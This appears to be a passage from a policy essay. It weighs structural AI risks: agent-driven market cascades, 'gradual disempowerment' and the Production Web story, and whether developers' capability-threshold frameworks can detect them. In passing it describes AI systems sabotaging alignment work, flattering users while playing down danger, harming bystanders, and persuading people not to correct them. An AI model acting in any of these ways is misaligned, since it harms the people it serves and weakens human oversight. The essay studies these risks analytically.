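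A broader objection is that existing rules already deal with such failures. The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence for this, since prices steadied as soon as trading resumed. The wider circuit breakers in force that day did not trigger, because they required a 10% fall in the Dow. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares and clearer rules for cancelling mistaken trades, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes. *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure and the Flash Crash* judged that such reforms should help, but that another crash with a different trigger was still possible. On 24 August 2015, the new safeguards halted trading nearly 1,300 times, and the halts made it harder to price funds that held the affected shares.

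Suppose the exchange in the six-agent example stops trading when the price reaches 94, after two sales. The other four agents still have orders to sell at that price, so they will sell when trading resumes, unless new buyers have pushed the price above 96. A pause therefore works by giving other people and programs time to step in. It would help less if most of them were programs that ran on similar models and had reached the same conclusion.

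A pause also doesn't help when prices stay too high, because nothing sudden happens. Competition law covers price-fixing, but it generally requires some kind of agreement between the firms, and the agents in these experiments never made one. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" partly for that reason. Even so, in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as Fish and colleagues report.

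The objection is strongest for stock exchanges, which have a single operator who can see every trade and halt all trading at once. AI agents are beginning to interact in many places that have no such operator. Nobody can pause every assistant that is booking tables or appointments in a city, and in a military crisis a different government controls each side's systems.

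## Can gradual changes across society amount to a catastrophe?

A market crash is hard to miss, and an exchange can respond to it within seconds. But people could lose influence over their economies and governments so slowly that there is never an obvious moment to intervene. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this "gradual disempowerment". They argue that it could threaten humanity's existence even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

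### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The argument starts from the claim that societies serve people partly because of laws and good intentions, and partly because societies need people. Employers pay wages because they need workers, and governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, resign or refuse orders. Culture depends on people too, since a belief that led its followers to starve would soon have nobody to spread it.

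AI could weaken that need by doing the same work. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect their citizens more easily because they do not depend on taxing citizens' work. AI might also give governments more influence over what citizens believe, which would make it harder for people to organise against neglect.

Competition then puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One hands every decision to AI systems and grows by 10% a year, while the other has people approve its main decisions and grows by 7%. After 25 years, the second company is more than five times its original size, but its share of their combined business has fallen from half to a third. After 100 years, its share is about 6%. Its managers have grown steadily richer but lost most of their influence. As in the game with two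 developers, neither company can fix this alone.

Finally, a loss in one part of society makes losses elsewhere harder to correct. Voters could normally tax an economy that no longer paid them, and workers could use their bargaining power against a government that ignored them. But people without wages have less bargaining power, a government that does not need them has less reason to tax AI companies on their behalf, and AI-produced media might persuade them that these changes are progress.

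| Premise | What it requires | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Societies serve people partly because they need their labour and consent | Need does much of the work, and laws and values could not replace it | Democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work |
| AI weakens that need | AI replaces people in nearly every important role, including management, policing and war | Customers and voters may insist on people in some roles |
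| Competition punishes those who hold back | The advantage of removing people is large and lasting, and no authority offsets it | A tax that cost the faster company three points of growth would keep the shares equal |
| Losses in one sphere weaken correction in the others | Failing institutions drag down healthy ones faster than healthy ones can repair them | The spheres support each other today, and might continue to |

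The oil comparison shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one. Institutions can therefore outlast the need that helped create them, at least for half a century. But oil did not replace Norway's soldiers, officials and voters, so Norway's experience is a milder test than the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

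They conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They also think the process could end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's land, food and energy, and a society that no longer needed people might put those resources to other uses.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, who had earlier worked with Krueger on how many people delegate to many AI systems, described a similar danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A process is "robust" if it continues when one participant drops out, and "agent-agnostic" if it matters little who plays which part. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

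Critch's main story is the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other, until they can operate without anything from outside. They sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against them, because competition law judges harm largely by the effect on consumers. People realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival only after they have become too dependent on the companies to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and farmland.

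Critch tells three versions of the story. In the second, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries give way. All three versions end the same way because competition favours faster production, whichever jobs are automated first.

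Critch recommends two kinds of remedy, which could work together. One is to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure by changing the rules under which companies deal with one another. The restaurant example also suggests that changing a whole group's plan can be easier than persuading one person to break away from it, so an industry-wide rule may achieve more than asking each developer to slow down.

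The three versions differ in many details, but governments fail to regulate successfully in all of them. They show that if regulation fails, the outcome does not depend on the order of events. Whether regulation would fail is the harder question, and the only reason given in the third version is that countries race to loosen their rules. The companies' software also has goals that nobody fully understands, so the story includes some misalignment as well as competition.

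### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of events that are disastrous only when added together. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that such a series is a second route to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller AI harms build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

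Suppose a society can absorb any shock of up to 100 units. Each year, AI-driven fraud, surveillance and job losses reduce this capacity by 5 units, and repairs restore 3. After 20 years, the capacity is 60, so the society could still survive a shock of 60. A year later, the capacity is 58, and the same shock would be catastrophic. Investigators would probably blame the shock, although it would have done no lasting harm in year one. If repairs had restored 5 units a year, the capacity would have stayed at 100.

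The accumulative hypothesis connects existential risk and AI ethics, which researchers often treat as separate subjects. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the technology's dangers, said that the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru were different from his own and not "existentially serious". In Kasirzadeh's account, misinformation, discrimination and loss of trust could be early steps towards an existential catastrophe. Without a threshold, though, almost any harm could count as such a step. Kasirzadeh lists ways to look for one, including historical precedents and expert judgment, but leaves evaluating it to others.

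Gradual disempowerment is slow throughout and may never involve a crisis, whereas an accumulative catastrophe builds slowly and ends quickly. The nuclear danger that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described is accumulative. The technology for tracking hidden missiles might improve a little every year without incident. Then a crisis that leaders would once have waited out could lead one of them to attack early.

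Armed forces could also give up control to AI in small steps. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice this loss of control until they had already ceded authority. Ceding authority would worsen strategic instability, because commanders who depended on AI advice would be less able to slow down in a crisis.

Gradual change could also concentrate power in the hands of a few people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of oil states. If AI systems do most of the work, governments and companies have less reason to invest in ordinary people, and wealth and influence flow to whoever owns the systems. This can happen without anyone planning it, and the researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes it from coups in which a small group deliberately uses AI to seize power. Davidson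 finds the coups more worrying because they would concentrate power further.

### Whether people would see it coming and stop it

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that competition could take power from most people but doubts that it could take power from everyone. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies, land and computers, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax most of it. People with money would still decide which cultural works sell. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though AI is well aligned are ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

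Davidson's argument depends on who can enforce ownership. Property is secure only while courts and police protect it, and today a person who loses their savings can still earn a living. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would depend much more on a state that needed them less. The argument is therefore more convincing when applied to the heads of governments and AI companies than to small shareholders.

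Davidson also expects people to notice a slow change, which would give them years to understand what was happening and more capable AI to help them deal with it. A sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond. If everyone were about to lose power, they would all have a strong reason to prevent it, and voters could remove politicians who let it happen. Davidson concludes that most work on the problem can wait.

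Time helps only if people can still act when they become alarmed. Early on, they would have votes, wages and jobs that employers need them to do. Later they might keep the vote while officials relied on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws. The British monarchy shows how a formal position can outlast real influence. The tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is used. The monarchy's history also suggests, however, that those who are losing power tend to notice and resist. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost the throne in 1688.

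The next objection is that if each AI assistant were truthful and served its user's interests, it would warn the user about a gradual loss of control and suggest what to do. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and a handful of AI companies could all lose power while truthful, superhuman advisers explained what was happening. These leaders would be few enough to negotiate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

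One difficulty is that a government's AI systems may serve the government as an institution rather than anyone in it. A system meant to keep a ministry running could treat an elected minister's objections as an obstacle. If the systems served one leader personally, they would help that leader become a dictator. Another is that leaders would still have a reason to compete even if they were warned. A leader might knowingly accept a deal that brought decades of wealth and influence but left AI systems in charge afterwards, especially if rivals were taking similar deals.

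People might also choose assistants that do not warn them. Trying to build the most convincing version of the thesis, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms selling products based on the companies' models. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down the danger. They come to think that if an AI system wants to spend money on something worthless, it is none of their business. More careful people stay in control of their own investments, but they start fewer AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected.

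The story relies on AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. Davidson doubts that this would last, because developers would set millions of very capable systems to work on alignment. Those systems would either be aligned enough to make real progress or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is a more familiar danger. But the customers in the story do not want truthful assistants, so better alignment methods might go unused.

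Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since people can be selfish and incompetent and a well-aligned system might decide better. This is a serious objection to measuring harm by how many decisions people make. A patient who lets a surgeon operate has not lost control in a worrying way, partly because the patient can refuse the next operation. A society that relies on AI could likewise be judged partly by whether it could still refuse to do so.

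### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will change society as fast as many people expect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about their argument, describes four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use those products, and organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

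If they are right, AI will not soon replace people in nearly every important role, so the second premise will take much longer to come true. Governments would have many elections in which to respond. But gradual disempowerment could also take decades. In the earlier example, the cautious company's share took 25 years to fall from a half to a third. A change that is adopted slowly can also be hard to reverse. After forty years of electricity, for example, a factory owner would have found it hard to go back to steam.

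In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from AI systems that improve their own successors. Narayanan argued that even then, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Most of this does not contradict the thesis, which requires only a steady loss of bargaining power, and people can lose that while they still have jobs.

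*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. A war, a shortage of chips or a political backlash could break the trend. That is a fair reason to doubt any forecast that extends a trend for decades, but a break would not always help people regain influence. For example, a war might slow AI research and still lead governments to automate their armies faster.

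### Attempts to measure disempowerment

The thesis is hard to test because each step has an innocent explanation. A company that automates its accounts saves money whether or not it also contributes to a loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues want research to distinguish helpful uses of AI from those that displace people, find the points beyond which human influence becomes critically weak, and measure which remedies work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds that the idea still lacks a clear formal definition, even within military AI. It suggests tracking changes over long periods so that researchers might detect a trend before the worst effects occur.

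Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measure parts of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Many people could still be affected, since a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 severe cases in 100 million conversations. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for these effects, which supports Davidson's worry about what customers will choose.

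The study connects these conversations to the larger thesis through competition. Teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone before fully independent AI systems do. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing it. The conversation data show that such distortion sometimes happens, but they cannot show whether the teams prone to it would win.

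*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested a different route in a simulated grid world, where an AI assistant helped one user while a second person, the bystander, shared the same space. The assistant reduced the bystander's ability to reach their own goals in 27–96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions, although its only task was to help the user. More capable assistants did not always do more damage, and changing the assistant's objective greatly changed the results in the same layout. The simulation is much simpler than a national economy, but it is direct evidence that an assistant can serve one person well at another's expense. That weakens the hope that giving everyone a helpful assistant would be enough.

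*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for one person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person can expect to achieve with the adviser

Both amounts are measured by the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 10 alone and can expect 7 with the adviser, the index is 3. In the model, as the adviser's influence grows, the result the person can guarantee by their own choices shrinks. A benevolent adviser can make up for this by producing good results, so a person could depend completely on an adviser and still have a low index. The model also leaves out advisers who change what the person wants, a possibility central to the cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

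The case for a global and permanent loss rests mostly on the premise that losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, but none of the three studies measures whether they do. Researchers could look for evidence against this premise. For example, if wages fell sharply as a share of national income but elections continued to change how governments taxed and spent, the link between economic and political influence would look weaker than the thesis requires.

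### Measuring severity by lost influence

A gradual loss of influence could continue for decades without reaching a threshold defined by deaths or money. The two companies in the example both get richer every year, and in Critch's Production Web story, people enjoy cheap goods until near the end. That story and the worst outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe would both eventually exceed OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but by then it would be too late to act.

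Definitions of existential risk can cover such a loss much earlier. Kasirzadeh's definition, which draws on Ord, includes both extinction and an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Such a decline might include a healthy, prosperous population permanently losing the ability to change its society's direction, even if no one died. Shah and colleagues' phrase "significantly harm humanity" could be read the same way.

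*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes treating the loss of human agency as a harm in its own right. It scores people's effective influence over civilisation from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). People are permanently disempowered only if the score is low and they have permanently lost any realistic way to restore their influence, so the paper estimates the chance of permanent loss separately.

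A country can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. People living under a weak dictatorship might score 0.2 today but have a good chance of overthrowing it. A democracy might score 0.8 but have much worse prospects because it is about to hand its courts and army to AI systems and could never take them back. A regulator who looked only at current scores would wrongly worry more about the dictatorship.

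There is no agreed way to assign the scores, which depend on judgments about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The scale also doesn't specify how widely influence must be shared. Suppose a thousand people with obedient AI systems ran the world, and everyone else had no say. An assessor who considered only whether humans were in control could give a score near 1, while one who considered how many people had any influence could give a score near 0. Davidson thinks an extreme concentration of power is much more likely than the disempowerment of everyone, so the assessor's approach could determine whether the more likely outcome counts as a catastrophe.

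## Can capability thresholds detect mistakes and structural risks?

Developers can test a model's abilities far more easily than they can measure people's influence over civilisation. Capability thresholds depend on such tests being enough, which assumes that a model below some level of ability cannot contribute much to severe harm, however many people use it and whatever they use it for.

Google DeepMind makes this assumption a rule in version 3.1 of its framework. If a model reaches none of the company's Critical Capability Levels and none of the lower tracked levels, the company deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

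Capability thresholds work when a disaster requires a capability that the model lacks. A million copies of a model that knows no virology are no more use to a terrorist than one copy, so the developer can ignore how widely people use it. The case for thresholds is weaker for harms that grow with use.

Google DeepMind notes that a small private release may pose much less risk than a large public one, but it considers the scale of release only for models that have already reached a capability level. After a model's first release, the company repeats the full assessment only if a later version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk. So neither a hundredfold increase in users nor a move from drafting emails to dispatching ambulances would trigger a new assessment.

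OpenAI covers slightly more cases. A significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or adding major features, can require a new assessment, but only if the system has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. If the automated tests stay below their warning levels, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action.

### Better models can make more errors

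The number of mistakes to expect from a system depends on how much work it does as well as how good it is:

expected errors = number of tasks × error rate

Suppose a model does 1 million tasks a day and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, or 100 a day. Its successor gets only 1 in 100,000 wrong, so people give it 100 million tasks a day, and it makes 1,000 errors a day. To keep the number at 100, the error rate would have had to fall to 1 in a million.

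The harm also depends on how many errors checkers miss and how much damage each missed error does. The figures below assume that people check the newer model less carefully and give it more important work.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1 million | 100 million |
| Error rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Errors per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors that nobody catches | 10% | 50% |
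| Damage from each uncaught error | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected damage per day | $10,000 | $5 million |

The expected damage is 500 times as high, although the newer model is ten times as reliable. A developer can estimate the error rate by testing the model, at least for a known type of task. The other figures depend mostly on what customers use the model for and how closely they watch it.

This damage is not yet catastrophic. At $5 million a day, it would take about 110 years to reach $200 billion, roughly the level at which OpenAI defines harm as severe. Scattered errors cause severe harm only if one error can do enormous damage or if many happen at once, as with the shared fault in the power controllers. A developer who replaced capability thresholds with a limit on error rates would miss both dangers.

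Capability tests are also poorly suited to measuring reliability. To imitate a determined attacker, OpenAI tests a model at the highest settings, with the best available tools, and on a version that almost never refuses. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. This makes sense for misuse, because an attacker can try again after failing. But a model that gets a task right only half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A tester who counts only the best attempt would rate it as almost perfect, even though it is far too unreliable to run a power grid.

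Thresholds could still give indirect warning of mistakes. Utilities and hospitals mostly give important work to capable models, so a developer could treat rising ability as a sign that the stakes are about to rise. The existing thresholds don't do this well, because they measure abilities such as helping with weapons or finding software flaws. A model could be good enough to dispatch ambulances without being able to help anyone build a weapon. Capability thresholds would also miss cases where organisations give important work to simple software, as the trading firms did in 2010.

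### What tests of one model leave out

Multi-agent risk depends on how many systems there are, how alike they are and how they are connected, so even perfect knowledge of one model is not enough to assess it.

Suppose a developer tests a trading agent and finds that it sells 18% of the time when it sees another agent sell. In a market where each sale reaches five agents that have not yet reacted, one sale leads to 0.9 more on average (5 × 0.18). Those lead to another 0.81, and so on, for an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10 sales, including the first. If each sale reaches six agents, it leads to 1.08 more on average, and the chain can keep growing.

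| Market | Result of testing one agent | What follows the first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Each sale reaches five agents, which react independently | Sells 18% of the time | The chain dies out, after an average of 10 sales in all |
| Each sale reaches six agents, which react independently | Sells 18% of the time | About one chain in six grows until it runs out of agents |
| Each sale reaches five agents, and all agents in the market react alike | Sells 18% of the time | Nothing 82% of the time, and otherwise every agent sells |

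The developer would get the same test result in all three markets, but the outcome changes because of one extra connection, or because the agents share a model and respond to news in the same way. The number of agents then determines how large the crash can get.

A developer can test groups of agents together, as researchers did in the pricing experiments. But it has to guess how customers will connect them, and it can only imitate its rivals' agents. The results apply to one possible market, which may look quite different a month later.

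Google DeepMind recognises a similar problem in one area. It expects faster AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows" rather than from a single model, so its threshold for accelerated research refers to an effect, faster AI progress, and not to an ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a broad assessment of this effect, which found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

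This shows that a company can set a threshold for what a whole system does, including the people in it. Such a threshold is practical here because the research happens in the company's own laboratories. Google DeepMind does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it can use its own progress as evidence. No developer can observe the world's financial markets as closely, let alone how much influence voters have over their governments.

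Thresholds based on effects can also be triggered too late. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is met by either a superhuman research agent or several months of much faster progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calculates that at least three generations of models would pass before anyone could confirm such a speed-up. A market cascade that lasts minutes would end before anyone could confirm that it had crossed a threshold of this kind.

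### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI also has to decide which dangers deserve a threshold at all. The risk from a capability must meet all five of its criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal route to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** capability tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm would reach OpenAI's bar for deaths, injuries or economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators using the tools of 2021.
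- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel it immediately, or could not feasibly remedy it.

These criteria apply to a named capability, which is awkward for a shared fault because a fault is the absence of an ability. The table assumes the most natural candidates: the abilities to run infrastructure, to trade, and to do most jobs more cheaply than people. The verdicts are judgments about each case, not OpenAI's findings.

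| Criterion | Shared fault in infrastructure controllers | Cascade among market agents | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, though disputed |
| Measurable | Doubtful | No | No |
| Severe | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Net new | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to meet, because it requires only that a route be identifiable, even if it is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to gradual disempowerment in some detail. Davidson and others doubt several of its steps, but OpenAI's thresholds also cover events that have never happened, such as an AI system completing every step in making a biological threat without human help.

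The potential for severe harm is clearest with the controllers. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off power to millions of people in Texas for several days. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the losses at $80–130 billion. A longer, nationwide power failure could plausibly meet OpenAI's severity threshold.

A market cascade is harder to judge, because if a share price falls and recovers within an hour, only people who sold in between lose money, and the buyers gain what they lose. A cascade would probably have to bring down banks or payment systems to do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, as the 2008 crisis did without advanced AI. Nobody has shown or ruled out that AI agents would cause such a collapse.

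Gradual disempowerment would count as severe under OpenAI's definition if it ended in extinction, but not if it left people wealthy and permanently without influence.

"Net new" is hard to apply to the controllers because OpenAI wrote the criterion with attackers in mind. On a literal reading, the controllers fail it, since a storm or a faulty software update could already have caused a huge blackout in 2021. But cyberattacks and known biological weapons also existed in 2021, and they meet the criterion because AI could make them cheaper or available to more people. The equivalent question for accidents is whether AI would make them more frequent or larger. It could well do so if utilities replaced many different control systems with copies of one model. The same reasoning applies to markets, although the case is weaker because trading programs were already reacting to one another in 2010.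 Gradual disempowerment meets the criterion more easily, since the software of 2021 could not have replaced people in nearly every important role.

People would feel a blackout or a market crash immediately, so both meet the last criterion. A crash that an exchange could fully reverse by cancelling trades would not be severe.

Whether gradual disempowerment is irremediable depends on when the harm is considered to occur. It is irremediable by definition if it occurs when people lose their last realistic chance to regain influence, but if it occurs as soon as wages and bargaining power begin to fall, people can still use votes and taxes to remedy it.

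OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable resembles one that Meta proposed earlier, which Mowshowitz criticised at the time. Mowshowitz grants that the requirement has a point, because people can often deal with a slow harm after it starts, but argues that a highly persuasive AI system might convince them not to use the remedies they have. Gradual disempowerment could be similarly hard to reverse, because people would need the political and economic influence they had lost in order to regain it. A slow harm meets the criterion if it destroys the means of repair faster than people recognise the danger, but whether disempowerment would do that is an open question.

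The remaining criterion is measurability. A developer can measure how often a model fails when running a simulated power network, and whether several models fail on the same inputs. Both measurements would help, but they could miss a rare shared fault. They also test reliability, whereas OpenAI requires tests of capability. The controllers might meet the criterion if it is read loosely, but would not if it is read strictly.

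No test of one model can closely track the danger of a market cascade, as the 18% example shows. For disempowerment, a developer could measure precisely how many jobs a model can do and at what cost. This would bear on only one premise of the argument, that AI could replace people. It would not track whether laws, elections and customers would keep people influential anyway.

None of the three cases clearly passes all five criteria. The cascade and gradual disempowerment would fail even if OpenAI decided every doubtful criterion in their favour. None of the three is on OpenAI's list of research categories, though that is the obvious place for them.

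### The case against measurable dangers only

Mowshowitz mainly objects that the framework covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". OpenAI lists the plausible routes to harm and matches each with safeguards, which assumes that its staff can think of every important route in advance. Mowshowitz accepts this approach for models whose actions people can anticipate, but not for models more capable than the people making the list.

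Mowshowitz also objects to planning only for malicious users and misaligned models. Google DeepMind's research plan names mistakes and structural risks before setting them aside, and Mowshowitz had worries even about that longer list. OpenAI's framework omits both mistakes and structural risks. Its first version had a category for "unknown unknowns", which the second version dropped. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once an unknown danger becomes known, which in his view defeats the purpose of the category.

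Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to track dangers even when no one can measure them without more research. Staff would define High and Critical levels in words, make provisional judgments, and treat a model as High if they suspected it might be.

The best defence of OpenAI's approach is that crossing a threshold interrupts research and training, and a company will not keep accepting this for alarms that are usually false. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI paused a significant number of research workloads and some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

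OpenAI therefore wants tests with high precision (most alarms are right) and high recall (the tests catch most of the dangerous models). Suppose it assesses 1,000 versions of its models, and 20 of them are dangerous. Assessors working from a vague description catch 18 of the 20, but they also flag 30% of the safe versions, which is 294. Only 18 of their 312 alarms are right, or about 1 in 17. A sharper test that also catches 18 but flags just 2% of the safe versions would raise about 38 alarms, and nearly half would be right. Staff could reasonably stop work when the sharper test raises an alarm, but after a dozen false alarms based on the vague description, they would probably find reasons to carry on.

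A measurable rule is also harder to bend. Mowshowitz does not trust OpenAI's leadership to put safety first, and points out that it makes the final decision on releases and can rewrite the framework whenever it likes. But that distrust is a reason to want measurable thresholds, because executives under pressure to release a model can argue with a colleague's worry about market stability much more easily than with a test result published in advance.

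Existing thresholds are less measurable than the defence implies, which weakens it. OpenAI based its first warning about Astra on expert assessments as well as test results. Google DeepMind admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the developers' industry association, calls clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk "inherently difficult" to establish, because people keep finding new flaws and repairing old ones. Yet cyber risk is one of the easier risks to test. Developers already halt expensive work based on informed judgment, so the difference in measurability between cyberattacks and cascades is one of degree.

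The difference is still large. An expert who doubts Astra's test results can watch it attack a hardened browser, but no comparable demonstration exists for the gradual loss of human influence. OpenAI has good reason not to halt training over a danger it can assess only by argument. A company has to set priorities, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the criteria as identifying capabilities for which preparing in advance is a priority.

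But the defence concerns what should trigger an expensive response, such as halting a training run, and looking for a danger costs much less. Having two researchers spend a month on a simulation after each alarm is tolerable even if 16 in 17 alarms are false. OpenAI's category for unknown unknowns gave it a reason to do that cheaper work, and had no precise threshold that could have stopped a release by mistake. OpenAI gave up that reason when it dropped the category.

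## Should developers' frameworks include these risks, and in what form?

A company can include a risk in its framework in three ways: it can name the risk and explain how it treats it, assess the risk at set times and report the findings, or commit to delaying or limiting a release if the findings are bad enough. Google DeepMind does all three for cyberattacks but only names structural risks. People who argue about whether a risk is "in scope" often don't specify which of these they mean, although the three place very different burdens on the company.

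### The case for leaving structural risks out

Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they doubt that one could cause severe harm by itself. They leave out structural risks partly because these form a much larger group, in which each risk often needs its own remedy. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from human relationships, a population that relies on one assistant for its moral decisions, and AI that makes military attacks easier to deny.

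But the risks that developers already include also need different remedies from one another. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does nothing to protect a computer network. The variety of structural risks is a reason to choose carefully among them, and Shah and colleagues say that some of their own examples may not count as severe harm. A developer could leave the risks of AI companionship to others and still study how its own agents react to one another.

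Shah and colleagues also argue that structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, and that people may need a political debate to agree on what would count as a solution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed what such norms and institutions require: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them, and the political means to punish anyone who crosses them. A developer can't punish its rivals and shouldn't draw the lines alone, but it can do much of the monitoring, and its data would help others define the problem. So a developer should still measure its own contribution to a structural risk, even though it can't be expected to solve the risk.

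A longer list of risks could also make a framework worse. Few people can assess a model's biological or cyber abilities well, and every new topic competes with those for executives' attention. Developers also face the "evidence dilemma" that the latest International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for governments: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave society exposed.

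Legal duties can give developers a reason to leave risks out of their frameworks. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers make formal safety claims and report events that undermine them, but concedes that providers would then have a reason to make as few claims as possible. Companies that must comply with their published frameworks have a similar reason to keep them short. A quick screening step that ruled out most risks would weaken both incentives but not remove them.

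The remaining objection is that developers don't have the right to make these decisions. Suppose a developer refused to sell its model to tax offices because its staff believed that automating those offices would weaken voters' control over the government. The staff might be right, but nobody elected them, and by refusing, a private company would be steering a government. Bank supervisors and medicines regulators also know their own fields much better than an AI company does.

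This argument counts strongly against letting developers settle political questions, but only weakly against telling regulators what they need to know. For example, a bank supervisor may find out which model its banks use without learning that hospitals and power companies depend on the same one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that regulators' lack of resources and competence was usually the biggest obstacle to structural remedies within a country.

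### The case for including them

Developers decide how quickly to release an agent, how many people can use it, and whether it can spend money or only suggest purchases. These decisions affect the risk directly and don't require a new institution. Developers' control is limited, because customers also set permissions, and Hammond and colleagues point out that open-source agents may be hard to restrict once people have them. But a company that runs its model on its own servers can slow every copy at once, which no customer can do.

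Developers also hold usage data, which could reveal patterns that individual companies miss. The same error might appear once at each of 500 companies, and every one of them might dismiss it as a fluke. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that signs of harm can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build products on a model, so no one, including the developer, sees them all. That is a reason to combine data from several sources, including the developer, though collecting more data would raise privacy concerns.

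Developers have a further responsibility when many customers use the same model, because agents that react alike can destabilise a market. Ten thousand shops may each think they have their own pricing agent. The developer knows that they all use the same one, although it may not know how the shops affect each other.

Developers earn money from every extra agent, while other people would bear most of the losses from a crash. This is a good reason for somebody to act, but a company that profits from a risk is a poor judge of it. Taxes, liability and outside audits are therefore at least as justified as adding these risks to the company's own framework.

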